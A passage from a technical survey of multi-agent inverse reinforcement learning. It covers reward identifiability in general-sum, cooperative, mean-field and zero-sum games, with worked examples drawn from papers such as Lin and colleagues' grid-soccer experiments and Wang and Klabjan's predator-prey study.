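where $\Pi$ subtracts the average and the norm is the most that the payoff matrix can stretch a change in the opponent's probabilities. In the matching game the norm is 1, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for $\lambda>1/2$, exactly where the extra solutions vanish. Earlier conditions of this type required twice as much noise.

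The condition is also hard to check in IRL because it depends on the rewards being recovered. Observed play reveals only their average over the opponent's actions, and two rewards with the same average can have very different norms. A known limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of the rewards would help, because $\lambda>\tfrac12R_{\max}\sqrt{|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|}$ is always sufficient. But with five actions each, players that noisy would never choose one action more than about 2.2 times as often as another, so their behaviour would carry little information about their rewards.

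Most of Freihaut and Ramponi's results on noisy play still hold when the QRE isn't unique, because they never use uniqueness. The description of the feasible set, the formula for the averaged reward, the error bound and the rank condition for the averaged reward all start from an observed pair of policies that satisfies the QRE equations, whether or not other pairs do too. The sample bound also holds, since its criterion tests the estimated policies and not every equilibrium of the recovered game. But solving the recovered game is no longer guaranteed to reproduce what the players did. In the matching game at $\lambda\approx0.43$, an analyst who learned the true reward exactly could still predict a 20% frequency for action 1 after watching players choose it 80% of the time.

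Multiple equilibria can also help identify the rewards if the analyst can observe them separately. Let $x$ be the advantage of action 1 when the other player chooses action 1, and $y$ its advantage when the other player chooses action 2. One pair of players at the 80% equilibrium shows that $0.8x+0.2y=0.6$. A second pair with the same rewards, at the 20% equilibrium, shows that $0.2x+0.8y=-0.6$. The only solution is $x=1$ and $y=-1$, which is the matching game. The altered game, with $x=-1$ and $y=7$, satisfies the first equation but not the second.

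## What can be recovered when all players share one reward?

If all players share one reward, the analyst has one function to recover instead of one per player. How much of it can be recovered depends on how the players coordinate. Suppose first that a central controller chooses everyone's actions. The joint action $\mathbf a$ is then one large action, so the problem is single-agent inverse reinforcement learning and every single-agent result carries over. For example, if the controller chooses by a softmax rule and the analyst knows $P$ and $\lambda$, then $R(s,\mathbf a)$ is identifiable up to one free number per state.

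Even without noise, a controller's choices reveal more than a Nash equilibrium does. If two hunters with a shared reward settle on (Stag, Stag), we learn only that neither would gain by switching alone. A controller could have switched both at once, so if it picks (Stag, Stag), we also learn that this outcome is at least as good as (Hare, Hare).

The drawback is the number of joint actions. With five actions each, two players have 25 joint actions and ten players have almost ten million. Most of those will never appear in any data set, but the softmax formula requires a frequency for each one. Some neural-network methods avoid this problem by assuming that the joint Q-function splits into one part per player.

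### A controller for four traffic lights

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) introduced this setting in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$, and a controller chooses the joint action that maximises a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_ir_i$. The analyst knows the weights and sees the agents' actions, but not the controller itself.

The controller cares about the average reward per step, $\rho$, and not about a discounted total, so a traffic jam tomorrow counts as much as one today. The value of a state is then the total by which future rewards exceed the average:

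$$V(s)=r(s)-\rho+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a^*)\,V(s').$$

Here $\mathbf a^*$ is the observed joint action. Let $\bar r=\sum_iw_i(r_i-\rho_i)$ be the weighted reward after subtracting each agent's average. The observed action is optimal exactly when

$$(P_{\mathbf a^*}-P_{\mathbf a})(I-P_{\mathbf a^*})^{-1}\,\bar r\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other joint action }\mathbf a.$$

This is Ng and Russell's condition with joint actions and no discount factor. Without discounting, $I-P$ has no inverse because the rows of the transition matrix $P$ sum to 1. Natarajan and colleagues therefore replace $I-P$ with $I-(1-\epsilon)P$ for some small $\epsilon$. In these inequalities, this is equivalent to using a discount factor of $1-\epsilon$, although they distinguish $\epsilon$ from discounting because they drop it once they have the rewards.

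A reward of zero always satisfies the condition, so like Ng and Russell they prefer a wide margin. They look for the $\bar r$ that maximises

$$\sum_s\ \min_{\mathbf a\ne\mathbf a^*}\big(P_{\mathbf a^*}(s)-P_{\mathbf a}(s)\big)(I-P_{\mathbf a^*})^{-1}\,\bar r\;-\;c\,\|\bar r\|,$$

subject to the inequalities and a cap on the size of the rewards. The first term is the margin between the observed action and the second-best one, added up over states, and the second is a penalty on large rewards. With known weights this is a linear or quadratic program, depending on the norm. If the weights were unknown too, it would no longer be convex. The transition probabilities can be given, or the analyst can estimate them from the recorded trajectories.

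In the experiment, four agents control the signals at four intersections, two of which are near a highway. Each agent chooses which of four traffic flows gets a green light. It sees whether the density of cars waiting in each flow is low, medium or high, which gives it 81 local states. Together the agents have about 43 million states and 256 joint actions, too many for one program, so Natarajan and colleagues solved a separate program for each intersection and combined the rewards afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't test the joint inference, and it ignores how the signals at one intersection affect traffic at the next.

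The demonstrations came from hand-written priority rules, with about 15,000 state-action pairs per agent. The learner agreed with the rules in more and more states until it had seen about 8,000 examples, then began to deviate. In the simulator, queues grew under the rules but stayed nearly constant under the learner. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the learner found the correct reward and improved on the expert. Traffic did improve, but this doesn't show that the reward was correct. The inequalities require the expert's actions to be optimal under the recovered reward, so a learner that optimises this reward should copy the expert, apart from ties. The improvement more likely comes from the learner choosing actions at random, with softmax probabilities based on their values. Every direction therefore gets a green light sometimes, whereas the rules keep serving the top priority.

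Even with perfect data, the analyst could not recover each agent's reward, because behaviour depends only on the weighted sum. With equal weights, we can add any function of the state to agent 1's reward and subtract it from agent 2's, and the controller will act exactly as before. If two robots earn 10 points between them for carrying a table, the split could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 25 and −15. For $n$ agents this leaves $(n-1)|\mathcal S|$ free parameters, on top of any ambiguity in the sum. The split would affect behaviour only without the controller, when the robot that earns −15 would put the table down. The traffic experiment produces a split only because it assumes that each agent's reward depends on its own intersection alone.

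### Without a controller

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) point out in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* that Natarajan and colleagues use no game-theoretic model. This omission matters when team members choose independently, because their data then contain much less information about the reward. Later work by Lin and colleagues on general-sum games includes a cooperative variant.

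Suppose two players have two actions each, and both earn $m$ if their actions match and nothing otherwise. A softmax controller with $\lambda=1$ picks each of the two matching joint actions with probability 0.4 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The analyst computes $m=\log(0.4/0.1)=1.39$. Each player individually chooses each action half the time.

Now suppose the players choose independently, again taking each action half the time. Each action matches the other player's with probability one half, so both are worth $m/2$ and neither player has a reason to favour one. This is a QRE for every $m$, so the data would look the same if matching were worth 0, 1.39 or 100, or if the players wanted to mismatch. Other equilibria exist only at low temperatures, as in the previous section's matching game. Here they require $m>2\lambda$, so there are none at $m=1.39$ and $\lambda=1$. If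 the players settle on one of these other equilibria and the analyst knows that this is a matching game, the analyst can recover $m$ from their action frequencies.

An analyst who wrongly assumes a controller would not notice the problem. Because each joint action appears 25% of the time, the log ratio is zero, and the analyst would conclude that matching is worth nothing.

The example from the previous section has 10 states, two players, five actions per player and 250 unknown rewards. We can count the loss in this example, assuming that the analyst knows $P$ and $\lambda$.

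| What the analyst observes | Independent equations | Rewards left free |
|---|---|---|
| One player of a general-sum QRE | 40 | 210 |
| Two independent players with a shared reward | at most 80 | at least 170 |
| A softmax controller | 240 | 10 |

Sharing a reward can double the number of equations for recovering it. But most of the information about the reward in a central controller's behaviour comes from the correlation between the players' actions, and the actions of independent players are uncorrelated. Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) argue in *Dec-AIRL* that human-robot teams still need a decentralised model, and report that theirs did significantly better than earlier techniques in both domains they tried.

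### Swarms

Agents can also "share" a reward in a weaker sense, where they all have the same reward *function* but each collects its own reward. For example, two drivers who both hate waiting have the same function but still compete for the same gap in traffic. This symmetry prior reduces $n$ unknown functions to one without assuming that the agents are a team.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) treat agents as interchangeable. They reject Natarajan and colleagues' central controller as inappropriate for self-organising systems such as schools of fish. In their model, each agent sees only its neighbourhood. It receives a reward $R(o)$ that depends on its observation $o$, and it follows the same policy $\pi(o)$ as every other agent. Because the agents are interchangeable, any two with the same observation have the same expected return.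 The analyst therefore has only one value function to estimate and can run a standard single-agent algorithm that repeatedly finds a policy for the current reward, estimates its value and adjusts the reward.

Šošić and colleagues look for a symmetric Nash equilibrium by simulation, so their method needs a simulator but no table of transition probabilities. At first, half of the agents explore at random while the rest act greedily, and the share of explorers then shrinks to zero. They have no proof that this converges, though it did in all their runs.

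They tested the method on the Vicsek model of flocking, in which 200 particles move around a square and each turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, with some noise. Each agent observed only how far its direction was from that average. The learned reward was highest for agents aligned with their neighbours. A swarm trained on it aligned almost as well as the original, and clearly better than one trained on a hand-made reward given only for near-perfect alignment. The learned reward can't be compared with a true one, because the original particles follow a fixed rule and don't maximise anything. The test shows that a simple local reward can reproduce the flock, though other rewards might do so equally well.

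The reward is even more ambiguous when agents can't see the whole swarm. An agent that can't tell two swarm states apart has to act the same way in both, so its action only needs to be best on average over the two. Šošić and colleagues show that the feasible rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities after this averaging, and that the resulting set contains every reward that would be feasible if agents saw the whole swarm. *Show me what you want* (2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to design robot swarms from demonstrations.

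### When does a population act like one agent?

For very large populations, a mean-field game replaces the list of everyone's states with the fraction of agents in each state. A single agent is too small to affect these fractions, but its reward depends on them.

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to infer rewards in this setting. It models Twitter users moving between topics and treats the whole population as one decision process. The state is the distribution of users over topics, the action is a table giving the probability that a user on topic $i$ moves to topic $j$, and the reward is the average reward of all users. Multiplying the current distribution by the table gives the next state, so there are no other dynamics to learn. Single-agent methods can then be applied, and the paper uses maximum-entropy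 inference with a neural network as the reward.

The data covered 406 users in Atlanta and 15 topics over 27 days, each divided into 16 hourly steps. The recovered reward was highest when users moved towards topics that were already popular. On six held-out days, the error in the predicted final distribution was 58% smaller than with vector autoregression, a standard time-series model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* that this reduction is valid only for a fully cooperative population. The single decision process describes a controller that maximises the average reward and accounts for how moving people changes the crowd, and therefore what each topic will be worth in the next hour. A selfish individual takes the future crowd as given. Yang and colleagues overlook this difference when they treat the sum of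 the individuals' values as the controller's value in their proof.

A road example shows how large the error can be. Drivers choose between a side road worth 0 and a highway worth $1-kx$, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers on the highway and $k$ is the cost of congestion. The analyst sees 80% of drivers on the highway. Selfish drivers join until the two roads are equally good, so

$$1-kx=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=1.25.$$

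A controller would maximise the average reward $x(1-kx)$, so

$$1-2kx=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=0.625.$$

If the drivers are selfish, the analyst who assumes a controller underestimates the cost of congestion by half. (Chen and colleagues also remark that an equilibrium is socially optimal whenever it is the only one. This example is a counterexample. With $k=1.25$ the only equilibrium earns an average of 0, and putting 40% of drivers on the highway would earn 0.2. That makes their case against the reduction stronger.)

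Their own method works at the level of the individual. It estimates the crowd at each step by counting how many recorded agents are in each state, and then holds the crowd fixed. This leaves the single-agent problem of finding a reward under which the observed policy is a best response to that crowd. The method doesn't depend on whether the crowd is good for anyone, so it works for both selfish and cooperative populations. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it needs a simulator.

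Chen and colleagues compared their individual-level method with the population-level method on five small models with 100 agents each. In the three competitive models, their method came close to the expert's behaviour, but the population-level method didn't. Both did well in the two cooperative models, but the individual-level method needed fewer games because it gets 100 trajectories from each game, while the population-level method gets only one. The gap in the competitive models remained when they changed the dynamics.

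Their theorem shows that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions, but so is a constant reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward can be identified. Because the crowd is held fixed, the data also don't determine the reward for other crowds. In the road example, selfish play shows only that the highway is worth 0 when 80% of drivers use it. To get $k=1.25$, the analyst had to assume that the reward is linear and that an empty highway is worth 1.

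The analyst also has to know how selfish the drivers are. Suppose each driver counts a fraction $\alpha$ of the harm it does to others. The condition becomes $1-(1+\alpha)kx=0$, and the data determine only the product $(1+\alpha)k$. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) separate altruism from costs by assuming that a regulator sets, and so knows, the cost of crowding. They also assume that the regulator knows the dynamics and that all costs are quadratic. Each agent's equilibrium action is then linear in its state, and the regulator can infer the agent's private cost of effort from the slope and its altruism from the intercept. With 100 simulated agents, they recovered the cost of effort almost exactly, and the estimate of altruism tightened as they observed more rounds. The simulated agents followed the assumed equilibrium perfectly, so the test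 doesn't show how the method performs when real people deviate from it.

Other recent papers on large populations change different assumptions. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, Cao, Li and Wang (2026) assume a fully cooperative population with quadratic costs. They recover cost weights that reproduce the expert's behaviour, either from known dynamics or from trajectories alone if the data are varied enough. Several sets of weights do this equally well, and Cao, Li and Wang characterise them all. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies Natarajan and colleagues' average-reward criterion to large populations. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) relax the symmetry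 prior. Their demonstrations come from populations with different, unknown objectives, which they distinguish using a hidden variable.

### When one of the players has to learn the reward

In all of this work, the players know their reward and the analyst watches from outside. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead study a Markov game in which a human and a robot share one reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The human knows the parameter $\theta$, while the robot has only a prior over it. They contrast this kind of cooperation with that in Natarajan and colleagues' work, where all the players know the reward.

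Because the robot's later actions affect the human's reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about that reward. In their example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.54$, a human who ignored the robot's turn would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. The robot would conclude that paperclips are better and make 90, for a total of 49.68. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Teaching lowers the reward from the human's turn by 0.08 but raises the reward from the robot's turn by 1.4.

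An observer who assumes that people act as if alone would infer from the human's choice that the human is exactly indifferent, $\theta=0.5$. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, so it can go wrong when the demonstrator is trying to help. Both players know the transition probabilities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Finding that pair means solving a single decision process with a hidden state, which is hard but much easier than solving a general cooperative game with private information.

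*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) also makes the learner a player who doesn't know the shared reward, and proves that some environments are ideal for learning that reward.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* how much a robot can lose by treating its partner as a demonstrator. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants one of two shapes, A or B. At the human's turn, only a block on the side is right for A, but a block on the side and a block on top are equally good for B. Suppose the robot starts with belief $b$ in A and sees a block on the side. If it assumes a perfectly rational human working alone, its new belief is

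$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, the probability of A stays below one half after one demonstration, so the robot finishes shape B, and the human has no move that would get shape A. The robot has to act after that one demonstration, whereas an outside observer could wait for more, each of which would double the odds in favour of A.

In their solution, the human anticipates how the robot will interpret each move. A human who wants B puts the block on top, because that move only makes sense if the goal is B. A robot that expects this can infer A from a block placed on the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium. Once the robot knows the goal, the pair can act like a single controller choosing joint actions.

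The robot's inference now depends on its assumption that the human is teaching. Someone who wants B but isn't thinking about the robot will put the block on the side half the time, and will then get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is still the more controllable one, because the human can get either shape by choosing the right move.

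## What does optimal play reveal in a zero-sum game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, both players' behaviour gives information about player 1's reward function $R(s,a,b)$. An action that player 1 avoids can't be better for player 1 than the ones it uses, and an action that player 2 avoids can't be worse for player 1 than the ones player 2 uses.

The zero-sum prior also removes the coordination problem of general-sum games. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but all of them have the same value, and any equilibrium policy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for player 2. Two players who solve the game separately therefore can't miscoordinate, though they can still play badly if they solved it with the wrong reward.

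### The minimax conditions

Suppose that both players are exactly optimal, with policies $\mu(a\mid s)$ and $\nu(b\mid s)$, and let $V(s)$ be the resulting value to player 1. Player 1 wants $V$ to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. The policies are an equilibrium exactly when, in every state and for every $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{b'}\nu(b'\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b')\ \le\ V(s)\ \le\ \sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a',b).$$

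The left inequality means no action earns player 1 more than $V(s)$ against $\nu$. The right one means no action of player 2 holds player 1 below $V(s)$ against $\mu$. For any action a player uses, the inequality holds with equality, because $V(s)$ is the average payoff over those actions.

These conditions are linear in the reward if the analyst knows $P$ and both policies. Let $P_{\mu\nu}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed play, and $R_{\mu\nu}(s)$ the average reward in state $s$. As in the single-agent problem, $V=(I-\gamma P_{\mu\nu})^{-1}R_{\mu\nu}$, so $V$ is a weighted sum of the rewards. $Q$ is also a weighted sum of the rewards, because it adds the discounted expected value of the next state to $R$. If the reward depends on the state alone, the conditions reduce to Ng and Russell's single-agent condition applied once to each player, with the inequality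 reversed for player 2.

In the running example with 10 states and five actions per player, this gives 100 inequalities for 250 unknown rewards. If both players use all their actions, at most 80 of the resulting equations are independent, the same number as for two independent players who share a reward. Pure play reveals less because it gives only inequalities in each state, and the immediate rewards for 16 of the 25 joint actions don't appear in them.

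As in the single-agent problem, an all-zero reward always satisfies the conditions, and so does any feasible reward multiplied by a positive number.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. An analyst who sees this play knows that each player is indifferent between heads (H) and tails (T), so

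$$R_{HH}+R_{HT}=R_{TH}+R_{TT},\qquad R_{HH}+R_{TH}=R_{HT}+R_{TT}.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations gives $R_{HH}=R_{TT}$ and $R_{HT}=R_{TH}$, and any payoff matrix that satisfies these two equalities fits. A match could be worth 1 point or 100, or player 1 could want to *mismatch*. The same ambiguity arises in any zero-sum Markov game in which both players use every action in every state, because all the conditions are then equalities and $-R$ fits whenever $R$ does.

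Unequal frequencies reveal a little more. If player 1 wins 3 points for two heads, 1 for two tails and nothing for a mismatch, both players show heads 25% of the time. The analyst can infer from this that both mismatches have the same payoff, and that the payoff for two heads differs from it by three times as much as the payoff for two tails does. The size and sign of these differences remain unknown.

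The sign of the reward matters only if the game changes. For example, if player 1 can see player 2's coin before choosing, someone who plays for player 1 with the sign reversed will mismatch every time and lose every round.

In a Markov game, the same equations hold for Q-values, and the analyst needs $P$ to turn them into equations about immediate rewards.

### Choosing a reward with a prior

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, choose among the feasible rewards with a Gaussian prior. The analyst specifies a mean $m$, which is a guess at every reward, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how errors in those guesses are related. The likelihood is 1 if the observed policies are optimal for $R$ and 0 otherwise. The most probable reward then solves

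$$\min_R\ \tfrac12(R-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(R-m)\quad\text{subject to the minimax conditions.}$$

This is a convex quadratic program, so standard solvers can find the answer. It requires the transition probabilities, the discount factor and both players' complete policies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can't learn a mixed policy exactly from finitely many actions.

Their likelihood assumes that each reward of interest has only one pair of optimal policies. The all-zero reward violates this assumption because it makes every pair of policies optimal. A likelihood that accounted for all those pairs would be very low for the zero reward, since the observed pair would be one of infinitely many. The simplified likelihood assigns it the same value as any other feasible reward, so only the prior can exclude it.

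The program returns the feasible reward closest to the prior mean, where $\Sigma$ determines what counts as close. If the mean already fits the observed play, the program returns it unchanged. A mean of zero fits any play, so it always returns zero. In matching pennies, suppose the analyst guesses 3 for two heads, 1 for two tails and −1 for each mismatch, with independent errors. Given 50:50 play, the program changes the two matches to 2 each and leaves the mismatches at −1. If all four guesses had the opposite signs, all four answers would too.

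### Soccer on a grid

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game in which players A and B move on a 4×5 grid. Each can stand still or step in one of four directions, and whoever has the ball can also shoot from any square. A player scores by carrying the ball into one of two goal squares or by shooting successfully. When the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The discount factor is 0.9.

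The game has 800 states, and its rules imply 24,000 rewards to recover but only 8,800 inequalities to constrain them. Lin and colleagues computed the optimal policies for the true game and supplied them to the method, so sampling error did not affect the results.

They tried three prior means:

- **Possession:** a player gets 0.8 points in every state in which it has the ball.
- **Four squares:** a player gets 1 point for having the ball on any of the four squares at the scoring end, and 0.5 for any shot.
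- **Two squares:** the same, but with only the two real goal squares.

They combined each mean with two covariance matrices. The first treats all rewards as independent. The second correlates rewards to reflect the analyst's beliefs that a shot from a given square is worth the same wherever the opponent stands, and that all actions other than shooting are worth the same within a state.

The recovered rewards were tested in a new setting, where the probability that the ball changes hands was lowered to 0.4. A new player, C, used the recovered rewards to play 10,000 rounds against B, who knew the true ones. The last column counts only games that somebody won. The error is the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities of a successful shot.

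| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Games won by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Independent | 0.45 | 0% |
| Possession | Linked | 0.07 | 49.6% |
| Four squares | Independent | 0.22 | 37.6% |
| Four squares | Linked | 0.04 | 49.7% |
| Two squares | Independent | 0.21 | 37.6% |
| Two squares | Linked | 0.03 | 49.2% |

C won 50% of the games with the true rewards and 23% with random moves. The possession prior with independent rewards did worse than random play, probably because C had no reason to score. The game assigns the ball at random after a goal, so a player who values only possession would rather keep it than score.

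Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance matters more than the mean. The worst mean with linked rewards did beat the best mean with independent ones, because linking reduces the number of unknowns from 24,000 to about 840. A single number for a shot from a given square replaces 100 separate rewards for the opponent's possible positions and moves, so evidence about one of those rewards applies to all of them.

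Without the links, the data improved the initial guesses only a little. In a companion paper, Lin and colleagues list the true shot probabilities as 100% in the goal squares, then 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% with increasing distance, and zero in the far corners. Against these, the possession guess has an error of about 0.5 before any inference, and the guess of 0.5 for every shot has an error of about 0.3. Observing perfect play in all 800 states lowered these errors only to 0.45 and a little over 0.2.

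However, the comparison between mean and covariance isn't quite fair. The linked covariance is exactly right for this game, whereas even the best mean tested gives every shot the same value. An exactly correct mean would have produced no error with either covariance, because it would already have fitted the data. Most of the accuracy came from the prior's information about which rewards are equal. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that this information can improve accuracy more than a rough guess at the rewards' size.

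Recovery also got worse when the ball rarely changed hands. If a player has a 0.2 probability of losing the ball each time it meets an opponent, it still has the ball after four meetings about 41% of the time, so it never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 30% or 10% of the time. The observer learns that those shots aren't worth taking but not how bad they are.

### Is the game model necessary?

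An observer who knows B's policy could treat B as part of the environment and apply a single-agent method to A. The companion paper tests this alternative, which uses only A's half of the minimax conditions and recovers A's reward averaged over B's actions.

Lin and colleagues gave both methods linked priors, then had A play with the rewards from the single-agent method against B with those from the zero-sum method, for 5,000 rounds in each setting. With the original probability of 0.6 that the ball changes hands, B won every decisive game under the possession and two-squares priors, and 63% of them under the four-squares prior.

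They suggest that the single-agent method fails because it misses information about the equilibrium. Averaging does lose important information here, because when B has the ball, A's averaged reward doesn't separate B's shots from B's other moves, and A can't tell which shots to prevent. But the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. The single-agent method lost every counted game with both the least and the most accurate prior mean, and did best with the one in between. The results also exclude games without a winner, so a player who almost never scores can lose 100% of the counted games.

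### Imperfect play

A single mistake by a player can make exact minimax conditions rule out the true reward. Suppose B once shoots from a far corner, where a shot never succeeds. If the estimated policy includes that shot, the conditions require it to be as good as B's best alternative, which it is not under the true reward.

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, therefore allow the demonstrators, or experts, to make mistakes. They argue that hardly anyone believes Go players or sports teams play a Nash equilibrium. Let $\mu^E$ and $\nu^E$ be the experts' policies, and $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ equilibrium policies under a candidate reward $R$. Wang and Klabjan look for the reward that minimises

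$$\mathbb E_s\Big[V_R^{\mu^*,\nu^E}(s)-V_R^{\mu^E,\nu^*}(s)\Big].$$

The first term is what player 1 earns by playing the equilibrium policy against the expert player 2, which is at least the value of the game. The second term is what the expert player 1 earns against an equilibrium opponent, which is at most that value. The difference is the total that the two experts lose against equilibrium opponents.

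This objective is a weaker test than the Nash gap. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads and tails with equal probability gets the same average payoff against any policy, so the objective is zero even for two experts who always show heads, although player 2 could win every round by switching to tails. A reward can therefore bring the objective to zero without making the observed play an equilibrium.

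The algorithm alternates between finding equilibrium policies and updating the reward. To approximate player 1's equilibrium policy, Wang and Klabjan train a neural network against an opponent network that learns to beat it. The opponent trains in about nine of every ten steps, which keeps it close to a best response. A separate run with the roles reversed produces player 2's policy. Wang and Klabjan prove that this training problem has no local maxima when the policy is a table of probabilities, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

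Periodically, the algorithm checks that both policies are close to equilibrium and then adjusts the reward, which is also a neural network. Because the experts' policies are unknown outside the recorded states, the expert chooses only the first action in each simulated game, and the equilibrium policies choose the rest. Wang and Klabjan assume that $P$ is known, but the algorithm only samples from it, so a simulator that can start from any recorded state would be enough.

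In their experiment, two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 grid, which gives 390,625 states. One side controls both predators and the other both prey, so each side has 25 joint actions. The predators' reward is minus the distance from the more isolated prey to its nearest predator. If one prey is 5 steps from its nearest predator and the other is 3 steps from its own, the predators receive −5. The demonstrations came from near-equilibrium policies in which each animal made a wrong move 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. At 20%, all four moved as intended in only 41% of steps.

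Wang and Klabjan compared their method with neural-network adaptations of Lin and colleagues' method and of a 2012 method by Reddy and colleagues. The table gives ranges over the three error rates. The losses measure how far the recovered policies fell short of equilibrium play under the true reward.

| Method | Correlation with true reward | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Klabjan | 0.65 to 0.68 | 10–13% | 4–9% |
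| Lin and colleagues, adapted | −0.02 to 0.28 | 24–69% | about 33% |
| Reddy and colleagues, adapted | −0.31 to 0.11 | 100–200% | 39–42% |

The correlation of 0.65 could come entirely from the prior that Wang and Klabjan place on the reward. They add this prior because an all-zero reward also minimises the objective. It favours rewards that have a fixed spread and fall as the *average* distance between predators and prey rises. If the four animals stand on random squares, that average has a correlation of roughly 0.75 with the distance used in the true reward.

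The recovered policies are better evidence that the demonstrations helped. Early in training, when the prior still dominated, the prey ran to opposite corners and the predators waited on the diagonal between them. By the end, the predators coordinated their pursuit, and both sides performed much closer to equilibrium under the true reward. Performance also changed little as errors became more common, but these errors were random, and people who consistently misjudge a situation would be a harder test.

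The comparison with the other two methods also deserves some caution. Both originally used tables and far smaller games, so Wang and Klabjan had to sample the constraints or past policies to run them at this scale. All three methods used the same prior term, so correlations near zero mean that the adapted methods ended up further from the true reward than the average distance alone is.

Lin and colleagues published a journal version, *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, in 2018, the same year as Wang and Klabjan's paper. More recently, Barbara and colleagues returned to exact play in one-shot games, but they estimate the whole feasible set of rewards instead of selecting one. Other recent work assumes noisy play. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* recovers rewards from a QRE, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the QRE's temperature as well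 as the rewards.

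## What does noisy play reveal in a zero-sum game?

An observer cannot infer the size or the sign of the payoffs in matching pennies if both players play exactly optimally. When play is noisy, as in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the observer can infer from the action frequencies how much better one action is than another.

### Linear equations from frequencies

Start with a one-shot game in which player 1 has $m$ actions, player 2 has $n$, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount $Q(a,b)$. Take the logarithm of each player's QRE formula and subtract the equation for a reference action, here action 1:

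$$\sum_b\nu(b)\big[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)\big]=\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},\qquad \sum_a\mu(a)\big[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)\big]=-\lambda\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

The minus sign appears because player 2 wants $Q$ to be low. There is one equation for each action other than each player's reference action, so there are $m+n-2$ equations. They are linear in the payoffs once the analyst knows the frequencies and the temperature.

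Exact equilibrium play that uses every action gives equations with the same left-hand sides but zeros on the right. Noise replaces those zeros with measured numbers without adding any equations. This fixes the size and sign of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff in a solution by the same factor no longer gives another solution.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, published in 2025 and extended in 2026, Liao and colleagues build a method on this system of equations. A zero-sum game has only one QRE, unlike many general-sum games, so solving the game with any payoffs that satisfy the equations reproduces the observed play.

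With five actions each, there are 8 equations for 25 payoffs. Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that payoffs are linear in known features:

$$Q(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^\top\theta.$$

Here $\phi(a,b)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the analyst can compute for any pair of actions, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. In soccer, for example, the features might record whether a player shoots and from how far. Substituting this into the equations and stacking them gives

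$$X\theta=\lambda y,$$

where $X$ contains differences in features, averaged over the opponent's policy, and $y$ contains the log ratios with their signs. The weights are identifiable if and only if $X$ has rank $d$. This rank condition requires at least as many equations as features, $d\le m+n-2$.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose each player has two actions, and player 1 receives $\theta_1$ if both choose action 1, $\theta_2$ if both choose action 2, and nothing if they mismatch. The temperature is $\lambda=1$. Player 1 chooses action 1 in 40% of rounds and player 2 does so in 30%. The equations are

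$$0.7\,\theta_2-0.3\,\theta_1=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405,\qquad 0.6\,\theta_2-0.4\,\theta_1=-\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=-0.847.$$

The only solution is $\theta_1\approx 8.36$ and $\theta_2\approx 4.16$. Player 1 wants to match, and matching on action 1 is worth about twice as much as matching on action 2.

The data determine that ratio much better than they determine the size of the payoffs. If the analyst misjudges player 1's 40% as 41%, the answer changes to 7.34 and 3.67, and at 39% it changes to 9.62 and 4.76. The ratio stays between 2.00 and 2.02. An error of one percentage point is typical after about 2,400 rounds, so even a fairly large data set leaves the size uncertain by more than 10%.

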